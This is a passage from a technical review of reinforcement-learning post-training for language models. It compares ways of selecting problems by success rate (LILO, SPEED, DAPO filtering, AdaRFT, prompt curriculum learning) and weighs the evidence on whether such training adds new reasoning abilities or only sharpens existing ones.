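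A varied pool of problems can give a selection rule more to choose from, whereas the sceptical view expects variety to make selection unnecessary. In *CircuitLens*, a 2026 study that scores problems by the model's internal "reasoning circuits", selection beat random choice by up to 2.9 per cent on a diverse pool of mathematics problems but had no detectable effect on a pool of olympiad problems. Low-scoring problems worked better for a model with seven billion parameters and high-scoring ones for a model with 1.5 billion, so a rule tuned on one model could be wrong for another.

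The length of training may matter more than the size of the pool. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how accuracy grows with computation. They found that a run's progress fits the curve

gain so far = final gain ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the computation used, M is the amount at which the run has made half its final gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods have the same final gain and B = 2, but one has half the M of the other. When the slower method has made 50 per cent of its gain, the faster one has made 80. With ten times as much computation, the figures are 99 and 99.75. An experiment that stops early would find a large benefit from the faster method, and one that runs to the plateau would find almost none. The image experiments had the same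 pattern, with easy-first schedules helping only in short runs when the labels were clean.

Khatri and colleagues place curricula among the choices that mainly affect efficiency and hardly change final accuracy, but their own trials are less clear-cut. Estimated final accuracy rose when they left zero-signal problems out of the update, and also when they permanently dropped problems once the model had solved them at least 90 per cent of the time. When they later removed single components from their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar final accuracy but learned somewhat less efficiently. From three repeat runs, they estimated a margin of error of about two percentage points on final accuracy, so a small effect of selection could easily go unnoticed.

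## Which success rate trains language models fastest, counting the cost of selection

Experiments on training at the edge of competence often test two rules at once. The DAPO recipe drops tasks that the model always or never solves, since they give no training signal, but treats a problem solved 5 per cent of the time the same as one solved half the time. Other methods also prefer problems with success rates near the middle. Comparing such a method with plain GRPO measures both effects together, because any rule that prefers the middle also drops the extremes.

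Foster, Bae and Zhang, each with colleagues, have theorems that predict an advantage for intermediate problems, and all three groups also ran training experiments. Two other groups explicitly aim for a success rate of one half. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the success rate on each problem, then pick the problems with predictions closest to 50 per cent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the difficulty when the model gets more than half of a batch right and lower it when the model gets less than half right.

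The table covers mathematics problems, except for the dice puzzles in the last row. A gain of 2.5× means the baseline needed 2.5 times as many updates or hours to reach a similar accuracy. The hours for Gao and colleagues come from Papernotes' summary of *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*. RLOO is a policy-gradient method much like GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. VinePPO replaces PPO's second network with many extra rollouts.

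| Study | Model and data | Selection rule | Baseline | Gain | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Rho-Math-1B, MATH | Highest p(1 − p) | PPO | 2.5× | Updates |
| Foster and colleagues | Rho-Math-1B, GSM8K | Highest p(1 − p) | VinePPO | 3.3× | Updates |
| Foster and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ORZ57K | Highest p(1 − p) | GRPO | 1.5× | Updates |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | Average reward near 50% | PPO | 1.3× | Updates |
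| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | Mixed results in a short trial | RLOO | 3.0× | Hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | Mixed results in a short trial | DAPO | 3.0× | Hours |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Predicted rate near 50% | GRPO | 2.1× | Hours |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DeepScaleR | Predicted rate near 50% | DAPO-style filter | 1.7× | Hours |
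| Bae and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, NuminaMath | Rates of 30–70% | GRPO | +3.8 points | Final accuracy |
| Bae and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, NuminaMath | Rates of 30–70% | GRPO | +2.2 points | Final accuracy |
| Faro and colleagues | Dice puzzles | Drop zero-signal tasks | Random draw | −6.5 points | Accuracy at equal rollouts |

Selection wins every comparison in updates or hours, and loses the one that holds the number of rollouts equal.

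### What it costs to fill a batch

Suppose a batch needs 64 problems with eight rollouts each, and 40 per cent of the problems in the pool give mixed groups. Without a filter, the model generates 512 rollouts per update, and about 26 of the 64 groups are mixed and therefore useful. Under DAPO's rule, sampling continues until all 64 groups are mixed, which takes about 160 problems and 1,280 rollouts. Each update then has 2.5 times as many mixed groups but needs 2.5 times as many rollouts, so both methods use 20 rollouts per mixed group.

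So dropping zero-signal groups after generating them saves no rollouts. A trainer could get the same 64 useful groups by drawing 160 problems at random for each update, since the other groups add nothing to the gradient under GRPO. Dropping them reduces the number of updates needed by roughly as much as a larger batch would.

The training times that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with this. They ran RLOO, which does not filter, and DAPO, which does, in three settings and timed how long each took to reach four target accuracies. DAPO was slower in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though the two recipes also differ in ways other than filtering.

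The SPEED method saves rollouts by generating only part of each group before deciding whether to finish it. If each group has 24 rollouts, and 40 per cent of problems in the pool have a success rate of one half while the rest give no signal, generating every group in full takes 60 rollouts per useful group. Trying each problem four times first, and finishing only the groups with mixed results, takes about 31.

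Screening can also use more rollouts than it saves, because a short trial misses rare successes. Four attempts at a problem with a 5 per cent success rate give a mixed result 19 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for 24 attempts. If all the useful problems in a pool were that hard, screening would save rollouts only when useful problems made up less than about 62 per cent of the pool. If their success rate were 20 per cent, the threshold would be about 87 per cent. Screening therefore saves rollouts when the pool contains many problems that the model always fails or always solves, but wastes them when most of those problems have already been removed.

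SPEED was faster in all 26 comparisons in which both versions reached the target, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. Seven of the speed-ups over DAPO on the larger model were at least 2.4-fold. The rule accepts any problem with both correct and incorrect attempts, but it still favours intermediate difficulty, because a problem with a 50 per cent success rate passes a four-attempt trial far more often than one with a 5 per cent rate. Longer trials weaken this bias, and accuracy rose more slowly when Zhang and colleagues used them. However, longer trials also use more rollouts, so this result does not isolate the benefit of intermediate difficulty.

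The preprint carries a notice of an unresolved issue, which applies to these results too. Papernotes reports that SPEED crashed in Gao and colleagues' tests because it trains partly on rollouts from an earlier version of the model. Zhang and colleagues saw no harm from using these older rollouts in their runs.

### LILO, which picks the most mixed problems

The method of Foster and colleagues, LILO, prefers the middle explicitly. For every update, it works as follows:

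1. Draw four times as many problems as the batch needs.
2. Let the current model attempt each of them eight times.
3. Score each problem by p(1 − p), using the share of successes as p.
4. Train on the quarter with the highest scores and discard the rest.

If training needs only eight rollouts per problem, the trainer reuses those from step 2. Otherwise, the model generates more for the chosen problems.

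LILO cut the number of updates by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 and raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The threefold cut in the paper's abstract comes from VinePPO, which generates so many rollouts anyway that LILO's selection lengthened an update only from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds. Training time therefore fell almost as much as the number of updates. With GRPO, LILO needed 1.5 times fewer updates but four times as many rollouts in each, or about 2.7 times as many rollouts in total.

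To work out when such a trade saves time, let G be the time to generate an ordinary batch and T the time to adjust the parameters. If selection multiplies the rollouts per update by k and divides the number of updates by s, it saves time when

kG + T < s(G + T)

For PPO on MATH, with k = 4 and s = 2.5, this means that generation must take less time than adjustment. Foster and colleagues' setup easily met this condition, with 20 seconds for generation and 200 for adjustment. With GRPO's smaller speed-up, generation must take less than a fifth of the adjustment time. Zhang and colleagues found that generation often takes about twice as long as adjustment. On such a system, LILO's fourfold sampling would have to cut the number of updates more than threefold to save time.

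Foster and colleagues also trained PPO on all the candidate rollouts, including the three-quarters that LILO would discard. This could rival LILO's accuracy, but it was much slower because it updated the parameters on four times as much data. On their equipment, much of LILO's advantage therefore came from skipping slow parameter updates on problems that contribute little to learning.

They suggest a way to find the same problems with fewer samples. The model tries each candidate twice, then the method assigns further attempts two at a time, favouring the problems with the highest current scores. It found batches almost as mixed as LILO's with a quarter of the samples, the same number that uniform sampling uses. If training on those batches works equally well, this would remove most of the objection about the extra sampling that selection requires.

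### What LILO's theorem proves

The theorem puts a ceiling on the improvement from one small update:

improvement ≤ step size × S × p(1 − p)

Here S is the average squared length of the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, which measures how strongly the attempt's probability depends on the model's parameters. If S is the same for all problems, the upper bound is highest at a success rate of 50 per cent. Foster and colleagues assume that certain quantities are uncorrelated, but for RLOO the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without this assumption.

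Like the signal-to-noise bound of Zhang and colleagues, this upper bound does not guarantee any improvement. Foster and colleagues nevertheless claim to prove, in the abstract of the conference version, that LILO "maximises the expected improvement of the model". In a later version they claim only that LILO allows the improvement to be large, which is closer to what an upper bound supports.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the argument further, as it did in the one-parameter model. The ceiling on the size of the update no longer depends on p, and the ceiling on the improvement is proportional only to √(p(1 − p)).

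Their measurements agree with this. For PPO, the learnability score had a correlation of 0.38 with the squared length of the gradient on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH. For GRPO with the division, the correlations were 0.13 on GSM8K and 0.38 on MATH. The GSM8K correlation was not statistically significant and explains less than 2 per cent of the variation.

Training on high-scoring problems also barely raised the accuracy of one model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, although LILO found plenty of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others. Foster and colleagues suggest limited capacity, overfitting or forgetting as possible causes.

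### The error in eight attempts

These rules all need an estimate of the success rate, and eight attempts give an imprecise one. If a model solves a problem four times in eight, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

The error matters more for a rule that selects problems with intermediate success rates than for one that only drops uniform groups. Suppose a trainer keeps problems with three to five successes in eight attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 50 per cent passes this filter 71 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 20 per cent passes 20 per cent of the time. If the pool contains four times as many of the harder problems, they make up slightly more than half of what passes. Training with a target of 50 per cent therefore includes problems from a much wider range of success rates, which makes it hard to distinguish experimentally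 from training with a target of 35 per cent.

Shi and colleagues ran 128 attempts at each problem and checked how closely smaller samples matched the resulting success rate. Estimates from 64 attempts were within five percentage points over 90 per cent of the time, and estimates from 40 attempts about 80 per cent of the time. These figures overstate the accuracy of small samples, because each sample was part of the 128 attempts it was compared with, and because the average includes problems with rates near 0 or 100 per cent, which are easy to estimate. For a problem with a true rate of 50 per cent, an estimate from 64 attempts is within five points only about six times in ten.

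### Cheaper estimates

A trainer can reuse attempts from earlier in the run to estimate a problem's success rate. In the Bayesian version, the trainer keeps counts of successes and failures for each problem, starting both at 1 to represent complete uncertainty. After two successes in eight attempts, the counts are 3 and 7, and the estimate is 30 per cent. After five successes in the next eight, the counts are 8 and 10, and the estimate is 44 per cent. Its standard error is about 11 points, compared with about 18 for eight attempts alone.

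But the model has changed between the two visits, so the older attempts are partly out of date. Halving the old counts before adding the new ones gives 6.5 and 6.5, an estimate of 50 per cent. Zeng and colleagues say this drift becomes a bigger problem as training goes on, and they re-estimate success rates after a fixed number of steps. With Bayesian estimates, their method finished 3.30 points above GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.82 points above it on a seven-billion-parameter model.

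Records become outdated fastest in large pools, because each problem comes up less often. A run that draws 512 problems per update from a collection of 57,000 returns to each one about every 111 updates. Reusing a selection can also cause overfitting. When Foster and colleagues kept a store of high-scoring problems and refreshed it every 50, 10 or even five updates, the model overfitted to them. The overfitting stopped only when they made a new selection for every update. The simulated robots of Rutherford and colleagues, however, had done well on selections 50 updates old.

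A predictor avoids both the wait and the attempts. In prompt curriculum learning, Gao and colleagues' method, a second model reads 2,048 candidate problems and predicts the main model's success rate on each. The trainer keeps the 512 with predictions nearest 50 per cent. The main model makes 16 attempts at each of those, and the trainer uses the results to correct the predictor. According to Papernotes, the predictions are about as accurate as estimates from three attempts. Such estimates are crude, but reading a problem takes far less computation than attempting it three times.

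Gao and colleagues report that their method finds intermediate problems 12.1 times faster than rollouts on MATH and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR. Those speedups apply only to the search for problems. In the comparisons above, training as a whole sped up by a factor of about two at most.

When problems are chosen one by one, the best-scoring ones may resemble each other, and predictors can also help correct this. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) selects for both predicted success rates near one half and variety within the batch. Sun, Guo and colleagues use an even simpler signal, the perplexity of the problem's text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the wording. Problems with lower perplexity tended to have higher success rates. A method that combines this signal with another way of making better use of rollouts matched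 its baseline with 41 per cent fewer rollouts.

### Targets of 20, 50 and 80 per cent

Shi and colleagues are among the few who compare different targets directly. Their method, AdaRFT, gives each problem a fixed difficulty between 0 and 100, the percentage of 128 attempts that a seven-billion-parameter model failed. Training uses the 1,024 problems closest to a target difficulty, which starts at 0 and changes after every batch:

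new target = old target + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

If the model gets 70 per cent of a batch right, the target rises by 19 points. The tanh function limits how far a very good or bad batch can move the target.

They replaced the 0.5 in this rule with 0.2 and 0.8 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each. The model with a target of 0.5 had the highest accuracy throughout. With one run per target and targets this far apart, the result suggests that a middling success rate is better than a low or high one, but it doesn't show which middling rate is best. Papernotes describes a similar test by Gao and colleagues, in which accuracy was highest at a target of 0.5 and fell as the target moved away from it.

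An average reward of 0.5 could also come from a batch that mixes problems the model always solves with problems it never solves. The problems' similar difficulty ratings make this less likely, but those ratings reflect how hard the problems are for a different model.

Part of AdaRFT's gain may come from the order of its problems, since it starts with the easiest. A fixed schedule that steadily raised the difficulty also needed fewer updates than plain PPO in three of six settings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports gains from adding an easy-to-hard schedule to DAPO, which already concentrates on groups that mix right and wrong answers.

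AdaRFT's reported savings leave out the compute used to rate the problems' difficulty. Rating 10,000 problems with 128 attempts each takes 1.28 million rollouts. If training makes one attempt per problem, as the algorithm is written, 100 updates on 1,024 problems each take about 102,000 rollouts, so the ratings would need 12.5 times as many rollouts as the training. Using such ratings makes sense if many runs share them or if they already exist. Having GPT-4o rate the problems from 1 to 5 took much less compute, and AdaRFT with those ratings still beat plain PPO, though by a smaller margin.

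The same experiments tested a simple filter that removed problems solved at most 10 or at least 90 per cent of the time before training began. It needed more updates than plain PPO in five of six settings. Such a filter discards problems that would have reached a useful difficulty as the model improved, and keeps others after the model has mastered them.

Longer solutions take more time to generate, which a count of rollouts doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K answer of about 200 tokens and an AIME answer of about 2,000. AdaRFT's updates were usually slightly quicker than PPO's, partly because it spent its early training on problems with short solutions. If harder problems take longer to attempt, the success rate that trains fastest per hour is higher than the one that trains fastest per rollout.

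Other teams have had mixed results with prompt curriculum learning. *HeaPA* (2026) reports that a version of the method clearly beat GRPO on one collection of mathematics problems and matched the allocation rule Reinforce-Ada. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the method beat uniform sampling on only one of the five tests.

### What developers keep

Developers who publish their methods mostly describe removing problems that are too easy or too hard. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Open Reasoner Zero, Kimi k1.5 and ZR1-1.5B, three models from early 2025, measured success rates on the whole dataset before training and removed such problems. Foster and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 4 team used increasingly difficult problems and filtered out those with zero advantage, the same criterion DAPO uses.

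Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 by sampling the remaining problems in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the success rate. This favours hard problems over those solved half the time. Prioritising levels by 1 − p also did well in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments once they had removed the impossible levels.

Zhang and colleagues note that the reports on Qwen2.5 and Kimi k1.5 mention a curriculum without giving its details. The practices that developers do describe suggest they see a clear benefit in avoiding tasks that give no training signal. These practices offer little support for a target success rate of one half, though a developer who had found such a target useful might not publish it.

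### How much comes from the middle

The one-parameter logistic model gives a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from removing useless problems and how much from favouring intermediate ones. In this model, a problem's gain from an update is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), where p is its success rate. Suppose 60 per cent of the problems in a pool are mastered or impossible, and the success rates of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Replacing the mastered and impossible problems with more like the rest multiplies the average gain per update by 2.5. Keeping only problems with success rates between 30 and 70 per cent multiplies it by another 1.7, and keeping only those at exactly 50 per cent would add a further factor of 1.1.

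Only two-fifths of the useful problems have success rates between 30 and 70 per cent, so a trainer who finds these by sampling has to try 2.5 times as many problems for a 1.7-fold gain. Selecting them this way therefore uses more rollouts than it saves. Selection is worthwhile when updating the parameters takes most of the compute, or when a predictor replaces most of the attempts.

Bae and colleagues ran the best experimental test, because they varied the range of success rates and kept the batch size fixed. They used 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems and averaged accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

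| Success rates kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Above 0%, below 100% | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| 10–90% | 28.4% | – |
| 20–80% | 29.8% | – |
| 30–70% | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 29.9% | – |
| Above 0%, including 100% | 24.9% | – |
| Below 100%, including 0% | 24.2% | – |

The band from 30 to 70 per cent scored highest at both model sizes. On the smaller model, the reported 27.3 per cent for dropping only the extremes appears to be an error, because the five scores in that row average 28.1. Using 28.1, dropping the extremes accounts for 1.8 points of the 3.8-point gain, and narrowing the band for the other 2.0. On the larger model, these steps account for 0.3 and 1.9 points respectively.

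The results for the one-sided filters in the last two rows cast doubt on differences of this size. In a pool with 30 per cent mastered problems, 30 per cent impossible and 40 per cent mixed, removing only the mastered ones raises the share of mixed groups from 40 to 57 per cent. That ought to help, yet the score fell by 2.1 points. Bae and colleagues also reward correct formatting and language, so the model may still learn something from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If that doesn't explain the fall, it suggests that chance can move these averages by about two points. Solving one more AIME problem, for instance, raises the smaller model's average by two-thirds of a point.

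The three narrowest bands performed almost equally well, as the theory predicts for a broad peak. The narrowest passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the updates, but it needed so many rollouts to fill each batch that training took longer overall. With 16 attempts per problem, chance alone makes the 40–60 per cent filter discard 45 per cent of the problems whose true success rate is exactly 50 per cent.

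The evidence is therefore stronger for dropping problems the model almost never or almost always solves than for favouring those in the middle. Dropping them helps most when the trainer can identify them with little computation. Favouring the middle probably helps too, perhaps by two percentage points of accuracy in these runs. The experiments don't justify extra computation to target a range of success rates narrower than roughly 30 to 70 per cent.

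## Whether frontier tasks add abilities or sharpen existing ones

Faster training is worth less if the model ends up solving only problems it could already solve with more attempts. Researchers test for this by comparing pass@1, which measures how reliably the model solves problems in a single attempt, with pass@k for a large k, usually 128 or 256. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

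Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one 30 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. Its pass@1 is 16 per cent and its pass@128 is 96 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 95 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent, pass@1 rises to 48 per cent while pass@128 falls to 56 per cent.

Neither measure can show that a problem is impossible for a model. If all 128 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. With unlimited attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. So a "new ability" in this debate can only mean that the success rate has risen from negligible to usable.

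### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve but doesn't enable them to solve new ones. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt or a few, but the original models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) steadily fell.

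A model trained with DAPO's filter for mixed groups, which selects problems at the edge of competence in the broad sense, also lost its early lead. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Trained models also give less varied answers, but making their output as random as the original model's did not close the gap.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 GSM8K problems after training that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 random attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent. Training made the model more reliable on these problems, which were at the edge of its competence.

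One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers, which become more likely as k grows. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces a version that also requires correct reasoning, and reports that trained models then stay ahead at every k. But luck can't explain all of the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

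In the strict sense, sharpening means making a model's most likely answers more likely, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model chooses a wrong answer two times in three and the right one otherwise. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them lowers the right answer's share from 33 to 20 per cent. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three small models on mathematics, both by sharpening alone and with rewards for correct answers. Sharpening alone brought only limited gains by comparison. The reward clearly adds information about which answers are right, but researchers still dispute whether the model could already produce the solutions that earn it.

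Measurements of the training process don't settle whether frontier tasks add abilities or sharpen existing ones. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of a model's parameters move in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning, so later updates mainly amplify changes that began early. That fits the sharpening view, but moving far enough in one direction could also turn a negligible success rate into a usable one.

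### The evidence for wider reach

Several experiments find gains at large k, though most rest on small numbers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares which AIME 2025 problems a four-billion-parameter model solved before training, after GRPO, and after MaxRL, the method that gives more weight to rare successes. The MaxRL version solved every problem the other two did, plus three more problems. The original model would also have been unlikely to write the MaxRL version's solutions.

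Tasks that take several rounds of interaction may leave more room for training to add new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained one 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the model gained three and lost three.

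*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that gather information over many steps. The trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the original's best in 16. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems, because better reliability could produce the same result. A model that solves a problem 3 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of solving it in 16 attempts. If training raises the rate to 25 per cent, two attempts give it a 44 per cent chance. The paper also reports solutions to problems that had never been solved before, which bears more directly on whether training adds abilities.

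Some of the disagreement may come from forgetting. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, a model practising hard problems can forget easy ones, which can hide its gains in heavily trained subjects. Models forget less on unfamiliar kinds of task, and pass@k can rise. Longer training might also help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a long training run called ProRL in which the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

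Training on solutions from a stronger model, or teacher, can more directly expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way had a higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) also selected problems by difficulty. In each of three rounds, they took 10 problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 that it failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

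However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the selection from the teacher's. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, whereas the smaller Qwen3 model in Qu and colleagues' experiments with hints started at 48 per cent. If many correct answers were cut off or badly formatted, part of the gain may come from fixing those errors. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also reports gains at every k up to 256 from a teacher-guided curriculum.

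### A model with a known history

All these studies start from models trained on vast amounts of internet text. When such a model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, nobody can rule out that it had already learned the method from that text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models from scratch on problems they generated themselves.

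Each problem describes a network of quantities, such as the numbers of schools in several fictional cities, and asks for one of them. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, until it could solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. It could also solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20.

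They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty.

| Operations in the GRPO problems | Reward during training | Reach on problems longer than those in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Levelled off | Little or no gain |
| 9–12 | Rose | Gain |
| 11–14 | Rose | Gain on both 11–14 and 15–20 |
| 17–20 | Levelled off | Little or no gain |

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of how many operations the training problems had. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, training at 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 per cent. Training at 17 to 20 operations, which is within the hardest test range, did not help in the same way because the model so rarely succeeded.

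This experiment is the best evidence that practice at the edge of competence can add abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue define that edge by a pass@128 above zero, not by a success rate of one half. They advise trainers to pick problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts. These include problems with success rates of a few per cent, so their advice is closer to practising the hardest solvable tasks than tasks of intermediate difficulty.

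The gain also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the pretraining data came from the upper end of the 2-to-10-operation range, and always ran GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations. When these harder pretraining problems made up a fifth of the data, GRPO raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When they made up more of the data, the model was better before GRPO, and GRPO added less.

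They also tested whether skills carry over to a story setting that was rare in pretraining. When two-operation problems in that setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. When they made up 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. In this experiment, reinforcement learning could combine skills the model already had but could not supply missing ones.

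The artificial setting lets the researchers know exactly what the model has seen, keep training and test problems apart, and change one thing at a time. But it tests only one kind of novelty, because every hard problem is a longer combination of familiar operations. A real mathematics problem may require a theorem the model barely knows, or an approach it wouldn't reach from its usual steps. The model is also tiny, with less than a tenth of the parameters of the smallest language models in most of the other experiments. Comparing four broad ranges can show that some practice is too easy and some too hard, but not which success rate is best.

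Zhang, Neubig and Yue believe that their results reconcile the two sides. They suggest that studies finding only sharpening have tested models on familiar subjects, where pretraining has left little room to extend what the models can solve. This explanation fits GSM8K, which recent models can almost fully solve given enough attempts. It fits AIME less well. Before this training, models still fail some AIME problems after hundreds of attempts, yet Yue and colleagues found that training made almost none of those problems solvable. The training problems may have been too easy to help, since many of their trained models had practised only on GSM8K and MATH.

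### How reliable steps add up

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple reason why better reliability can itself extend reach. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. The model would fail all of 128 attempts nearly three times in four, so a researcher would probably record the problem as beyond it. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the chance becomes

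0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

and the model has a 77 per cent chance of solving the problem within eight attempts. Each step has become a little over twice as reliable, and the whole solution about 70 times as likely. The same multiplication drives Huang and colleagues' theory of implicit curricula, in which practice on short chains makes long ones learnable.

On this view, sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones can be the same change measured at different scales. Before training, the model could already perform each step but could not, in practice, produce the full solution.

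To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues invented four systems of rules, including one based on a cipher machine and one on knitting instructions. They trained models from three families on 12,800 problems that each required a single operation, so the models never practised combining operations during this training. They then tested the models on problems requiring two to five operations. The original models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models could solve 22.6 per cent of those at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60 per cent.

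The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. However, the average reward started near zero and then jumped, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning the notation or how to present an answer. Training also made some models worse at operations they had already mastered, and the Llama and Gemma models declined more than Qwen.

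The calculation depends heavily on the steps failing independently. If one misunderstanding made all five fail together, the joint success rate would rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and the problem would have been solvable from the start. The calculation also assumes that the model knows which steps to take. A model that can carry out each step but doesn't know which ones it needs gains much less from making them reliable.

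In the study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, by contrast, practice on problems within the pretraining range did not extend what the model could solve. The results probably differ because this model had less left to learn. Pretraining had already taught it the basic operations, so easy problems could improve them little, whereas the invented rules were new to the models of Wang, Li and colleagues. Whether an operation is at the edge of competence depends on what the model has already learned.

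### How far gains travel between levels of difficulty

If practice at one level of difficulty improved performance at every other level equally, a trainer could pick whichever problems were easiest to write and check. Some results from 2024 were encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy examples did nearly as well on hard tests as models trained on hard examples. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on all of them, although their method relied on models trained to judge answers, which generalized to harder problems better than models trained to produce answers. In the *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) tests, however, models did best when training and test problems were of similar difficulty.

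Most of these studies relied at least partly on human judgements of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues instead used item response theory, with language models as the examinees. They collected answers from more than 4,000 models for each of six question sets, ranked the questions by difficulty and divided each set into ten equal groups. Human measures matched these rankings poorly. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH.

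They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were usually largest in neighbouring groups and shrank with distance in both directions. When the gap was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning. Models trained on the hardest questions in BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, became worse at the easy ones. Transfer was better on GSM8K for the Qwen models but mostly absent for the Llama models.

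The experiment is better evidence that transfer has limits than of where those limits are. A tenth of GSM8K's test set is only about 130 problems, so each score on it has a standard error of roughly three or four points. Training for five passes on so few examples could also damage a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The hardest groups probably also contain more questions with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model is marked wrong on those.

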